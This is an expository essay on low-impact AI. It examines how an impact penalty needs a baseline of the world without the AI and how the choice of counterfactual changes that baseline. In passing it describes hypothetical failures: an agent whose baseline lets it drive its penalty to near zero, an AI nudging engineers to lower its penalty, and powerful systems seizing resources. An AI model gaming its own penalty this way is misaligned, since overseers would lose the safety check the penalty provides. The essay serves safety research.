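# Asking an AI what would have happened had it not been switched on

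## Impact penalties and the need for a baseline

Low-impact AI, or reduced-impact AI, is an approach to AI safety that tries to keep a powerful system harmless by giving it a reason to leave most of the world alone. Designers usually do this by subtracting an impact penalty from the system's goal score. The penalty grows with how much the system changes the world. Computing it requires a baseline to compare the real world against, and an obvious candidate is the world as it would have been had the system never run. In the simplest version, the AI itself estimates this baseline while it is running, which causes many of the approach's problems.

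*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) motivates the approach with three modest instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system with one of these goals will do roughly what its owner meant because it has few other ways to succeed, but a very powerful system has many. It can make more paperclips by taking control of the Earth's resources and then colonizing other planets for theirs. It can keep an inbox clean by shutting down the internet, and it can rid a patient of cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Each plan satisfies the instruction as written, so the system could carry it out without malfunctioning.

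The most obvious way to make an instruction like "cure cancer" safer is to add what it left out, such as "don't kill anyone or inadvertently cause their death". But the list has to grow with the system's powers. A system that cannot kill people may still imprison them, or leave them free and miserable, so the designers add clauses about liberty and happiness, which they must then define. The list also covers only the harms they thought of. Some researchers hope that an AI could learn the missing clauses from people. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, preferred to change the problem. In *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, Armstrong (2015) describes his aim as replacing tasks like "define human happiness" with tasks like "define counterfactuals", which he thinks should be fundamentally easier, at least for some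 agents that people design themselves. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Whether this is a good trade depends on how hard counterfactuals are when the thing imagined to be different is the AI itself.

### The penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task (paperclips made, spam caught), R is a measure of the AI's impact on the world, and μ is a number that fixes how heavily impact weighs against the task. They want u to have an upper limit, and one that the AI can come close to without great difficulty. R has no upper limit. Without the cap on u, a sufficiently large pile of paperclips could pay for any amount of damage.

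*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) gives an example in which the task score u is 1 if at least one paperclip exists at the end and 0 if none does. The AI can do nothing, make a paperclip or two, or take over the universe. Because success is never quite certain, even an AI that needs only one paperclip has a reason to take over. Suppose, for illustration, that quietly making a paperclip succeeds with probability 0.99, and that commanding the resources of a galaxy raises this to 0.999999. An AI that cares only about u takes the galaxy, for a gain of about 0.01. With the penalty in place, it prefers the modest plan if the takeover's weighted impact is larger by more than that gain. But if the weight μ is too large, the penalty on even the modest plan exceeds its expected score, and the AI does nothing.

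*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) connects the idea with a test that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". Making such strawberries would require technology far beyond what people have. The penalty is meant to keep the AI from doing anything else.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler kind of penalty on agents built on language models, which could grant favours that harmed an absent team. Penalising such favours cut the rate of harm, among what the paper calls trap favours, from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success of those who asked for them fell by the same amount. So part of the gain in safety came from agents helping less. The experiment is only loosely related to the proposal above, because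 the experimenters had already decided whose losses counted, and the attraction of R is that nobody should have to decide that.

### Compared with what?

R is supposed to measure change, but the formula doesn't specify what to compare the world with. Over a year in which a spam filter runs, people die, prices rise, and perhaps a government falls, but the filter has almost nothing to do with these changes. To measure the filter's share, we need a baseline to compare with the world at the end of the year.

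Naiff and Goel divide the problem of low impact into three parts. The AI needs a default world for comparison, a measure of how far the actual world is from it, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The second and third parts are both hard. At the level of atoms, every action affects everything that comes after it, so the measure has to capture the differences that matter, and one based on displaced mass does this badly. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI notices that its work has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Compared with that much displaced mass, the death of every human being would count for almost nothing. Even a perfect measure of distance can't be used until someone has chosen which two worlds to compare.

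Researchers call the default world the baseline, and there are three main candidates for it. One is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Another is the inaction baseline, the world as it would be by now had the agent never run, or had it run and done nothing. The last is the stepwise inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from the present step on, given everything it has done so far. ("Doing nothing" here means taking some action that the designers have singled out for the purpose, such as an empty output; this is the null action.)

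The second of these looks the most natural, and Armstrong and Levinstein adopt it in the version where the AI never comes on at all. People ordinarily talk about impact this way. Someone who asks what a dam did to a valley wants to know how the valley differs from the same valley without the dam, not how it differs from the valley on the day construction began. A starting-state baseline counts everything anyone else has done in the meantime as the agent's impact, and the stepwise baseline treats the agent's own past actions as given. Using the world without the AI seems to avoid both problems. That world is also a safe reference point in the relevant sense, since an AI that never ran has presumably had very little impact, whatever else is wrong with that world. The intuition is older than the 2015 paper. Armstrong wrote in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) that a world without a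 reduced-impact AI would not be very different from the world with it. Inaction baselines have remained common since. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the typical method in this literature as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

A mistake about the baseline can be as bad as having no penalty. Suppose the AI believes that, without it, some other machine would already have turned the Earth's iron into paperclips. Then the AI can do the same and R will be close to zero, because by its calculation nothing has changed. Naiff and Goel point out that the reasoning needed to work out what would have happened otherwise depends on when the event occurs. Comparing the world with and without a future event takes causal reasoning, while the same comparison for a past event takes counterfactual reasoning. A running AI has already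 been switched on, so its baseline requires counterfactual reasoning.

### Three questions about a sprinkler

The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to give these distinctions a mathematical form, and he has long explained them with a garden sprinkler. His Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012), separates three questions: "What if I see?", "What if I do?", and what would have happened had I done things differently. These questions can have different answers even when they concern the same sprinkler.

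*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, gives a small example. The probability of rain is 30 per cent. The sprinkler is on when it is not raining and off when it is. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and otherwise it is not.

These sentences describe a causal model. Such a model has variables (here rain, sprinkler and grass) and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here the arrows run from rain to the sprinkler, from rain to the grass, and from the sprinkler to the grass. Each variable with arrows leading into it has a rule that determines its value from the variables those arrows come from. Rain has no arrow leading into it, so the model treats it as a background condition and assigns it a probability.

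Now suppose you look out of the window and see that the sprinkler is off. To condition on a fact is to revise your probabilities by keeping only the possibilities in which it is true. The sprinkler is off only when it rains, so every possibility that remains is a rainy one, and the grass is certainly green:

P(green | off) = 1

Suppose instead that you know nothing about the weather and turn the sprinkler off yourself. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes with the word "do". Your hand has taken over from the rule that normally governs the sprinkler, so the fact that it is off no longer tells you anything about rain. In the model, you cut the arrow from rain to the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "off", and leave all the other rules as they were. Rain keeps its 30 per cent, and without the sprinkler the grass is green only if it rains:

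P(green | do(off)) = 0.3

The counterfactual question comes after the event. The sprinkler was on, and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? You start with what you observed. Since the sprinkler was on, it was not raining, so the probability of rain drops from 30 per cent to zero. Keeping that conclusion, you cut the arrow into the sprinkler in the model as before, set the sprinkler to "off", and apply the remaining rules. With no rain and no sprinkler, the probability that the grass would have been green is 0.

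The sprinkler is off in all three cases, and the answers are 1, 0.3 and 0. The last two differ because the intervention was made without knowing the weather, while the counterfactual uses what the actual day revealed about it. The counterfactual keeps the past as it was and changes only what follows from the sprinkler. Pearl reasons the same way in his own version, where a running sprinkler is a sign of the dry season. Had the sprinkler been off, the season would still have been dry, and so the pavement would have been dry too.

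Records of what has happened cannot replace the model. The model's arrows and rules show that the grass in this garden depends on the sprinkler on every dry day. The daily log shows green grass every day, with the sprinkler on or off, so somebody who had only the log might reasonably conclude that the sprinkler makes no difference. This matters for AI because Hammond and colleagues count impact measures among the notions that depend on comparing outcomes across hypothetical worlds. They also admit that the counterfactual calculation needs rules that leave nothing to chance once the background is fixed, and that such rules are often hard to find outside toy examples.

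If the AI takes the sprinkler's place, conditioning looks like a risky way to find the baseline. Worlds in which the AI is off may mostly be worlds in which something else also went differently, such as the money running out or the laboratory burning down. The penalty would then count the absence of a fire as part of the AI's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but note that someone who cares about the AI's causal consequences may prefer a counterfactual notion. They can use conditional probability because, in their setup, a chance interruption in a wire decides whether the AI starts.

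Without an arrangement like this, the AI has to answer the counterfactual question about itself. The garden example is a poor guide to that case, because the person reasoning about the sprinkler is not one of the variables. A commenter on the post by Hammond and colleagues doubted that the reasoner is so separate even in the garden, since whoever divides the world into variables is also part of the world. A reply, apparently from one of the group, agreed that causal claims depend on the choice of variables, but said that all language has this problem and that careful checking usually handles it in practice. That seems right when a person is reasoning about a sprinkler.

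Armstrong's 2013 post calls it "asking for trouble" to have a working AI imagine the universe as it would be had it not been turned on. The AI knows that it is running, and all its observations since it started come from a world in which it is running, so its evidence contradicts the antecedent (the "if" part of the conditional). Supposing that it never ran also removes the calculation that is meant to produce the answer. The AI is also part of the world it models, so a complete model of that world would include the program that is working through the model.

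## Asking a running agent what would have happened had it stayed off

An agent was switched on some time ago by a signal sent down a wire, and its sensors have since built up a long record of the events around it. To compute the agent's impact penalty, its designers now tell it to suppose that something blocked the signal, and to work out what the world would be like today. Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* distinguishes four ways an AI might interpret this kind of instruction. They lead to different worlds, including some in which the AI is on.

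### Keeping the record

The most direct way is conditioning. The agent adds "the signal never arrived" to everything else it knows, including its record, and works out what is then probably true. Suppose, with invented numbers whose rough sizes are all that matter, that the record consists of a hundred yes-or-no readings, all of which match what happened outside the laboratory. When the start signal fails, the agent nearly always stays off, but with probability 10⁻¹² it comes on by another route, such as a stray current. If it is on, it gets all hundred readings right. If it is off, the same hundred bits could still turn up in its memory by chance. If each bit is as random as a coin toss, the probability of that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

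Among the possibilities in which the signal failed, only two fit the record. Either the AI came on by the other route, or it stayed off and its memory filled up with the right bits by accident. The odds in favour of "on by another route" are

10⁻¹² / 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ to 1

So the agent concludes that if the signal never arrived, it came on anyway. The baseline is then a world in which the AI has been running all along and has done everything it actually did, instead of the world without the AI that its designers wanted. R is therefore close to zero whatever the AI does. More evidence makes the problem worse, because each further reading doubles the odds that the AI came on without the signal.

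The designers could word the supposition more strictly, as "the AI was off, by whatever route". This rules out the stray current, but the agent still has to explain its record, and it will now favor any explanation more likely than pure accident. If there is a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that a prankster copied the readings into the memory of the switched-off machine, that explanation is about ten billion times more likely than accident. The baseline then contains a prankster with access to the laboratory, and the agent has to guess what else he did. If accident is the only explanation left, the agent must treat the hundred bits in its record as noise, and it loses everything it had learned from them about the outside world.

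This reasoning correctly answers a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019, revised August 2025) introduces its subject with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination that philosophers use to illustrate the difference. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. Similarly, if the signal didn't start the agent, something else did, but something else probably wouldn't have started it if the signal hadn't. Conditioning on all the evidence answers the "didn't" question, while an impact penalty depends on the answer to the "hadn't" question.

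Armstrong's own example is a murder trial in which RM is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, and that the jury must act as if he had not been there. A juror who obeys by conditioning keeps everything he has observed and adds that RM was not in the brawl. He must then explain why the journalist mentioned it and why the judge told the jury to ignore it. A conspiracy that put pressure on both of them is very unlikely, but it may be the best explanation left. Since framing a guilty man would not take a conspiracy, the juror concludes that RM is probably innocent. If RM also has the tattoo of the Montague gang, all of whose members joined the brawl, the juror must also suppose that a mad tattooist tattoos people in their sleep. The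 judge clearly did not intend this reasoning. Armstrong had used this kind of conditioning in an earlier proposal for AI incentives, and he attributes that proposal's main problems to it.

### Cutting the link

Armstrong's "causal" reading uses Pearl's intervention. The juror cuts the brawl off from whatever led to it and sets it to "false" by hand. This removes the need for the tattooist, because RM can now be a real Montague with a real tattoo who missed the brawl, and the juror doesn't have to explain his absence. (Armstrong calls the resulting set of beliefs inelegant, at the very least.) The conspiracy remains, because the remarks of the journalist and the judge come after the brawl, and the juror still has to explain having heard them. Similarly, an agent that blocks the signal by hand doesn't have to explain why the signal failed, but it still holds the record, so the odds for the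 stray current are still 10¹⁸ to 1.

This objection is fair if we intervene first and then explain the evidence. In Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, we explain the evidence first and then intervene, so the conspiracy does not arise.

The procedure needs a causal model like the one for the sprinkler, in which the background variables determine everything else. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) call this a structural causal model in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. In their definition, all the randomness comes from the background variables, which depend on factors outside the model.

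The steps are the same as for the sprinkler, and they have names: inferring the background from what actually happened is abduction, the intervention is action, and running the altered model forward is prediction. The University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, works through the case of a pupil called Joe. His homework H depends on encouragement X, and his exam score Y depends on both:

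H = 0.5X + U₁

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are background variables. Joe had X = 0.5 and H = 1, and he scored Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework? Abduction gives U₂ = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. This number stands for everything else that affected Joe's score. Action sets H to 2 and throws away the rule that normally determines it. Prediction gives

Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9

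Joe's actual score of 1.5 is used only to help find U₂, so nobody has to explain how he could have done twice the homework and still scored 1.5.

The agent's record can drop out in the same way. From the record the agent first infers the state of the background: what the weather was, who was in the building, and that the wire was working. Whether there was also a stray current on the day is something the record doesn't reveal, since the signal alone was enough to start the machine, so its probability stays at 10⁻¹² (assuming that it has nothing to do with the signal). Then the agent blocks the signal in the model, and then it predicts. The AI stays off unless there was a stray current, so the odds are now about 10¹² to 1 in favour of "off". In the predicted world there is no record, and none needs explaining. In symbols, Armstrong's version computes

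P(world | do(blocked), record)

which is the probability of a world in which somebody blocked the signal and the record turned up regardless. Pearl's version computes

P(world with the signal blocked | signal arrived, record)

where the record belongs to the actual world and the blocked signal to the hypothetical one. Salazar (2020), in *Causality*, explains that the background variables are what carries information from one to the other, which is why the evidence has to come first.

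The juror benefits too. He concludes from everything he has heard that RM was in the brawl and that nobody has been pressuring the judge. In the hypothetical case, he keeps the conclusion that there is no conspiracy but removes the brawl. The model then predicts that the journalist would have had nothing to blurt out, so the juror assesses RM on the rest of the evidence.

Armstrong also objects that the result of the causal reading depends on which way the arrows point, and changing the order doesn't answer this. If RM went to the brawl because he belonged to the gang, cutting the arrow leaves him a member. But if the brawl was his initiation, he would not have joined without it. Armstrong holds that many arrows can point either way, since most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. His example seems weaker than this general claim, because a juror could find out whether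 the gang initiates people by brawling. A start signal also leaves little doubt about direction, since the machine does not send the signal that starts it.

### Two models that no experiment separates

To follow Pearl's order, the agent needs the whole model, including the noise. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introductory post, illustrates this with a game of chance. Anyone who asks how the game would have gone after a different move must know whether the player would have got the same roll of the die or a fresh one. The rules of the game and the probabilities of the die don't determine this. According to lecture notes from UC Irvine (2024), the do-operator describes how a population behaves under an intervention, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case. An impact penalty is about one particular case, since the AI starts once, in one world.

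In an invented example, a storm strikes a town in the AI's first year with probability one half, whether the AI is on or off. The hidden state of the atmosphere, N, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two models fit these facts.

| Hidden state | Model A, AI on | Model A, AI off | Model B, AI on | Model B, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0 | no storm | no storm | storm | no storm |
| N = 1 | storm | storm | no storm | storm |

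In model A, the AI has no effect on the weather. In model B, the heat from its computers always reverses whether the storm strikes. Suppose the AI ran and the storm struck. Under model A, N was 1 and the storm would have struck anyway. Under model B, N was 0 and the town would have had no storm that year without the AI.

Researchers could install the AI in a thousand such towns, switch it on in a random selection of them, and count the storms. Storms would strike about half the towns where the AI was on and about half where it was off, as both models predict. Some towns might also follow model A and others model B, so the counts are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that this storm would have struck regardless. Yet a penalty that counts storms would be zero under model A and one storm under model B.

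Frequencies narrow down the answer least when the odds are even. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a forum post, considers two variables, the second of which matches the first three times in four. If both turn out to be 0, what would the second have been had the first been 1? If the mechanism copies the first variable three quarters of the time and reverses it otherwise, the matching zeros show that it was copying, so the answer is certainly 1. If it copies half the time and otherwise picks 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the first variable, the answer is 1 with probability two thirds. The frequencies therefore narrow down the answer but don't determine it. A commenter replied with Pearl's remedy of putting all the uncertainty into background variables, and added that the frequencies alone cannot in general show which model is right.

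The same problem arises beyond small examples. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question, about seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost all causal models, complete data of one kind are not enough to answer questions of the next kind. An agent could know the result of every possible experiment on its own switch and still be unable to work out its baseline.

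A medical example shows that people care about the difference. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have an 80 per cent survival rate, but half of the patients killed by the second, a tenth of everyone treated, would have lived without it. Doctors prefer the first treatment, which kills no one, and survival rates cannot justify that preference because they are the same for both.

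Richens and colleagues build a harm penalty similar to the impact penalty. It lowers an agent's score in proportion to how much worse off its user is than she would have been under some default action. They also show what goes wrong when an agent doesn't use counterfactuals, with the example of an assistant that manages an investment for a woman called Alice. One of its options is a trade that is certain to add ten dollars to her return. An assistant that is only risk-averse never makes this trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because its objective treats ordinary market fluctuations as though the assistant had caused them. The harm penalty avoids this problem, but the assistant needs the causal model to compute it. With less knowledge, the assistant can get an upper bound on the harm.

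Some questions that experiments leave open can be answered without a full model. The UCLA blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice describes a drug for which a randomised trial leaves two models open, one in which it is safe and one in which it kills some patients and saves others. A survey of similar patients who chose for themselves whether to take it could decide between the models, because patients' choices can carry information about their hidden condition. In the storm example, meteorologists could settle the question if they were able to measure N. A programmer who simulates a small world can rerun it with the same random numbers and the AI off. For the actual world, there are no similar planets to survey and no way to rerun the year, so the agent would have to know the mechanisms well enough to replay them in its model.

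### The nearest world without the AI

Armstrong's "closest world" reading lets the juror drop some of his observations. The juror imagines a trial at which the journalist and the judge never made their remarks and RM has no tattoo. He knows it isn't the trial he is sitting in, but it is an ordinary one without conspirators. Likewise, the agent would imagine a world with no record in it. This reading requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later.

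Philosophers have worked on such measures for half a century. In David Lewis's 1973 account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. (There are refinements for ties and for cases with no nearest world.) Lewis first meant overall similarity in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kit Fine's objection, which imagines that President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins is, so Lewis's account implies that there would have been no war.

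This objection is especially damaging to an impact penalty. The world without the AI that most resembles ours is one in which something else did the AI's work, perhaps a rival machine that made the same paperclips in the same week. If the agent took that world as its baseline, R would be small almost by construction, because the baseline was chosen for its closeness to the actual world and R measures the distance between them.

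In 1979 Lewis replaced everyday similarity with a ranking. The most important criterion is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, followed by making the region of exact match with our world as big as possible, and then avoiding small local violations. Approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. Under this ranking the missiles fly, because a short circuit would require an extra violation and produce only approximate resemblance. For the agent, the closest world is exactly like ours until just before the start signal, when a tiny violation of physical law blows a fuse and events then take their natural course. A world does not rank as closer because the rival machine keeps later events familiar.

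Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, shows why the tiny violation is hard to avoid. Suppose the laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws, settles everything that happens later. It is natural to think that if you had blinked a moment ago, the distant past and the laws would both have been the same. But the same past and laws lead to the same present, in which you didn't blink, so if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps the past and the laws fixed concludes that if it had been off, it would have been on, which is the same useless answer reached by an agent that keeps its whole record fixed.

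Lewis allows a brief, local break in the laws, whereas Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ. On Dorr's view, if you had blinked, the universe would have been very slightly different all the way back. Lewis doubted this because small differences grow, so a world that differed from ours long ago should by now differ a great deal. Dorr replies that in the best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as one likes for any finite time. The growth of small differences also supports his view, because worlds that have barely differed from ours up to a given moment can diverge widely in the next second. Very probably, in at least one of them you blink, or the fuse blows.

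Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, proposes keeping both the laws and the past. He accepts that if you had chosen differently, no law would have failed. He also accepts that if you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same way. But he rejects the principle that would combine these claims, that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. This fits how people talk about causes, but it is harder to see how a machine could use it. To measure R, the agent has to produce a baseline world and inspect it, and there is no single world in which the past, the laws and the AI's absence are all as Gallow describes.

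The choice between Lewis and Dorr probably matters little for the penalty. Both leave visible history unchanged until shortly before the signal, and a sensible R ignores differences at the scale of atoms. But the agent's model must allow either the past or the laws to differ, because an agent that is certain of both cannot coherently suppose that it is off.

If physics involves real chance, the fuse can blow with no change in the laws or the past, but then there is no single fact about what would follow. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, show how this affects the harm of an early death. Suppose that in three of the nearest worlds where a person survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 and 6, while in a fourth a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in agony, at −10. Then the value of her death lies anywhere between a loss of 6 and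 a gain of 10, and the nearest worlds nearly always include a freak one like the fourth. The same problem arises for R. In one of the nearest worlds without the AI, an extremely improbable accident destroys the city. Compared with that world, the AI seems to have either saved the city or caused an enormous disturbance, depending on how R counts. Determinism wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since different ways of producing the blown fuse can lead to different results for a coin toss an hour later.

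The philosopher Alan Hájek argues from such possibilities that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, a view he has defended since 2014 and again in 2025. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example, "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally". Quantum mechanics gives a minute chance that all the air would leave the room, so he might not breathe normally. Some reply that conversational context excludes such remote possibilities. Others, including Alex Kocurek (2022), reply that these counterfactuals are unsettled rather than false. Designers of an AI can avoid much of this dispute by having the agent estimate how probable each future would have been, which gives freak accidents an appropriately tiny weight. Hájek makes an exception for counterfactuals about probabilities, though he regards them as unusual things to say, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*.

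### A blown fuse or a cancelled project

Probabilities change over time, so we have to choose when to evaluate them. The standard analysis in terms of chance uses the chance of C given A "shortly before" it was settled that A was false. That phrase doesn't specify an exact moment, and if time is continuous, there may be no last moment before the matter was settled. We could use the moment when A was most likely to come true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that might be a long time earlier.

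The difference is large for the agent. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the fuse had a one in ten thousand chance of blowing at the start signal, and that two years earlier a funding committee approved the project by five votes to four. Picking a point "shortly before" gives a world in which the fuse blew, and the building, computers and staff are all where they actually were on the morning of the launch. If we instead pick the moment when the AI was most likely never to run, the committee cancelled the project. In that world, the computers went to another buyer, the engineers have worked for other companies for two years, and the money has paid for something else.

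If the baseline is a cancelled project, R includes everything that went into building the AI, none of which the AI did. The AI could even lower its penalty by nudging the engineers into the jobs they would have had if the project had been cancelled. Using a blown fuse as the baseline isolates the effect of running the AI, which is what the penalty is meant to target. However, engineers replace blown fuses, so the AI might not stay off in that baseline.

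Ordinary language allows both readings. In an example from Frank Jackson, a friend who is not suicidal sits on the edge of a high roof with no net below. If he had jumped, he would have died. But we can also say that if he had jumped, it would have been because he had put up a net first. The second sentence is a "backtracking" counterfactual, which reasons from the supposed event back to what must have led to it. "If the AI hadn't been on, it would have been because the committee voted no" is another. Dorr observes that people usually hold nearly all of history fixed until shortly before the supposed event, which favours the fuse reading. He also thinks a suitable phrase is enough to prompt the other reading. Hájek suggested in 2025 that the context of a conversation supplies the relevant time. An AI computing a penalty has no such context, so its designers would have to specify the time.

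The change that keeps the AI off is sometimes better placed a little before the last possible moment. A large AI may run on ten thousand machines. Keeping it off by a change at the last instant would take ten thousand separate faults, which on Lewis's ranking starts to look like a widespread violation of law. A single change a minute earlier, before the start command went out to all the machines, would keep it off with a smaller violation. It also helps to pick an event that could easily have gone either way, which is part of the appeal of letting a chance event start the AI.

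### Asking somebody who knows less

Armstrong's last reading is for suppositions that contradict too much of what the reasoner knows. The juror can easily drop two observations. But if he has known RM since childhood, watched him plan the brawl for days, and saw it happen, he would have to deny a large part of his own life to imagine that RM was innocent. Armstrong compares this to expertise in other fields. Most people can readily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist who has spent a career working with evidence for about 66 million finds it much harder. Armstrong suggests that the reasoner look for the model closest to its own in which it isn't an expert. RM's friend would reason as a juror who had never met him, and then leave the brawl out.

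A running AI is an expert on whether it is running, because all its observations bear on the question. The nearest non-expert might be an engineer abroad who knows that the laboratory built an AI but hasn't heard whether it started. She can easily suppose that it didn't. But many other people also know less than the AI does, and they would describe different baselines. Someone who knows very little would have only a vague idea of what the world would be like if the AI had stayed off, while a newspaper reader would have come across the AI's effects and might have to attribute them to another machine.

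Armstrong accepts that the right model depends on the purpose of the supposition. If a television commentator gave the wrong date for the dinosaurs, a listener might only need to imagine that the commentator is reliable, and can ignore the fossils. If the supposition is that palaeontologists are hiding the true date, the expert should view them as an outsider would. People can usually tell which is meant. A commenter on *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* objected that most of the difficulty lies in this last step, since nobody has explained how a program would find the model that common sense implies. This seems right. A designer can calculate how the earlier readings go wrong, but here there isn't yet a procedure to check. Another commenter thought that people construct counterfactuals for particular purposes, and that the next step is to ask what the purpose is. He admitted that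 this is somewhat circular, because judging which counterfactuals work well means comparing possible worlds, and someone has to say which worlds are possible.

A more practical suggestion in the same discussion is to build a second agent and show it only observations from an approved list. The juror can't limit himself this way, because once he has heard about the brawl, he will notice small signs of gang membership in everything RM does. A program can be kept from information, so the second agent could estimate the baseline without ever seeing evidence that the AI is on. But the designers must leave out every observation the AI may have affected, and to know which those are, they need at least a rough idea of the AI's impact, which is what they set out to measure. The weather on the first morning is probably safe to include, but the price of copper a year later is not. As the AI keeps running,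 fewer and fewer new observations qualify, and eventually the designers can be confident only of those from before it started.

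## An agent that reasons about its own choices: the five-and-ten problem

Designers can withhold observations from an agent, but an agent that has its own source code can still work out a lot about itself. This matters for an impact penalty because the agent has to score several possible actions but will take only one. To score the others, it must suppose that it does something it will not do. If it can predict its choice from its code, each of these suppositions contradicts something it knows.

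*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a deliberately trivial case, the five-and-ten problem, to show how badly an agent's reasoning about its own choices can go wrong. A program can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its goal is only to maximize its money. Under a rule that looks sensible, it takes the five, and giving it more time to reason does not help.

### Why the program takes the five

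The case has two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent, A, spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

"If A takes 5, U pays x; and if A takes 10, U pays y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Since the ten-dollar note really is worth more, one would expect the search to find no such proof.

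It does find one, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is about formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as standard arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□S → S) → □S

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it can prove. This limit applies even to a reliable system, although the statement only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs.

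The proof of the theorem uses a sentence C that refers to itself: "if C is provable, then S". Suppose C is provable. Then the system can prove that C is provable, and combine this with C to prove S. We have assumed that the system proves "if S is provable, then S", so S follows. This argument establishes "if C is provable, then S", which is C. So C is provable, and therefore S is too.

For the five-and-ten problem, let S be the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing". The agent's system can reason as follows:

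1. Suppose S is provable. Then the search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent takes the five.
2. The universe pays five, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "if I take ten I get nothing" is true.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, then S.

By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. (Its search has a time limit, so strictly the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The conclusion holds if the limit is generous enough.)

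Nothing in this reasoning is false. S is true, but only because the agent does not take the ten, and "if I take ten I get a million" is true for the same reason. The agent has treated a trivially true conditional as a description of what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Because the agent never takes the ten, it also never sees what it would have received, which could expose the mistake.

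The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent that tries short proofs first, and acts on whichever comparison it proves first, will take the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But if the designers replace the universe with one that pays the same and is harder to analyse, the honest proof grows and the spurious one hardly does. Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, then

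P(paid 10 | takes 10) = P(paid 10 and takes 10) / P(takes 10) = 0/0

which is undefined.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three common assumptions about belief: an agent that believes both "if A, then B" and A also believes B, it believes that it has the beliefs it has, and it believes whatever its logic proves. Many standard logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with Löb's theorem, this would let an agent that can form self-referring sentences prove everything, including falsehoods. The paper offers two logics that avoid this problem. They would stop the derivation above, but the agent would still need a way to work out what it would have got by taking the ten-dollar note.

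### Never on, and on but idle

An AI asked what would have happened had it stayed off must suppose that a physical event went differently, which contradicts no fact about its code. Suppose that, given this morning's observations, the code returns "order one coil of wire". If the start signal had failed, no machine would have run the code this morning, but it would still be true that the code returns "order one coil of wire" when given those observations, just as 7 × 8 is 56 whether or not a calculator is switched on. The supposition does contradict the AI's evidence, which was the problem with conditioning, but Pearl's procedure can handle that.

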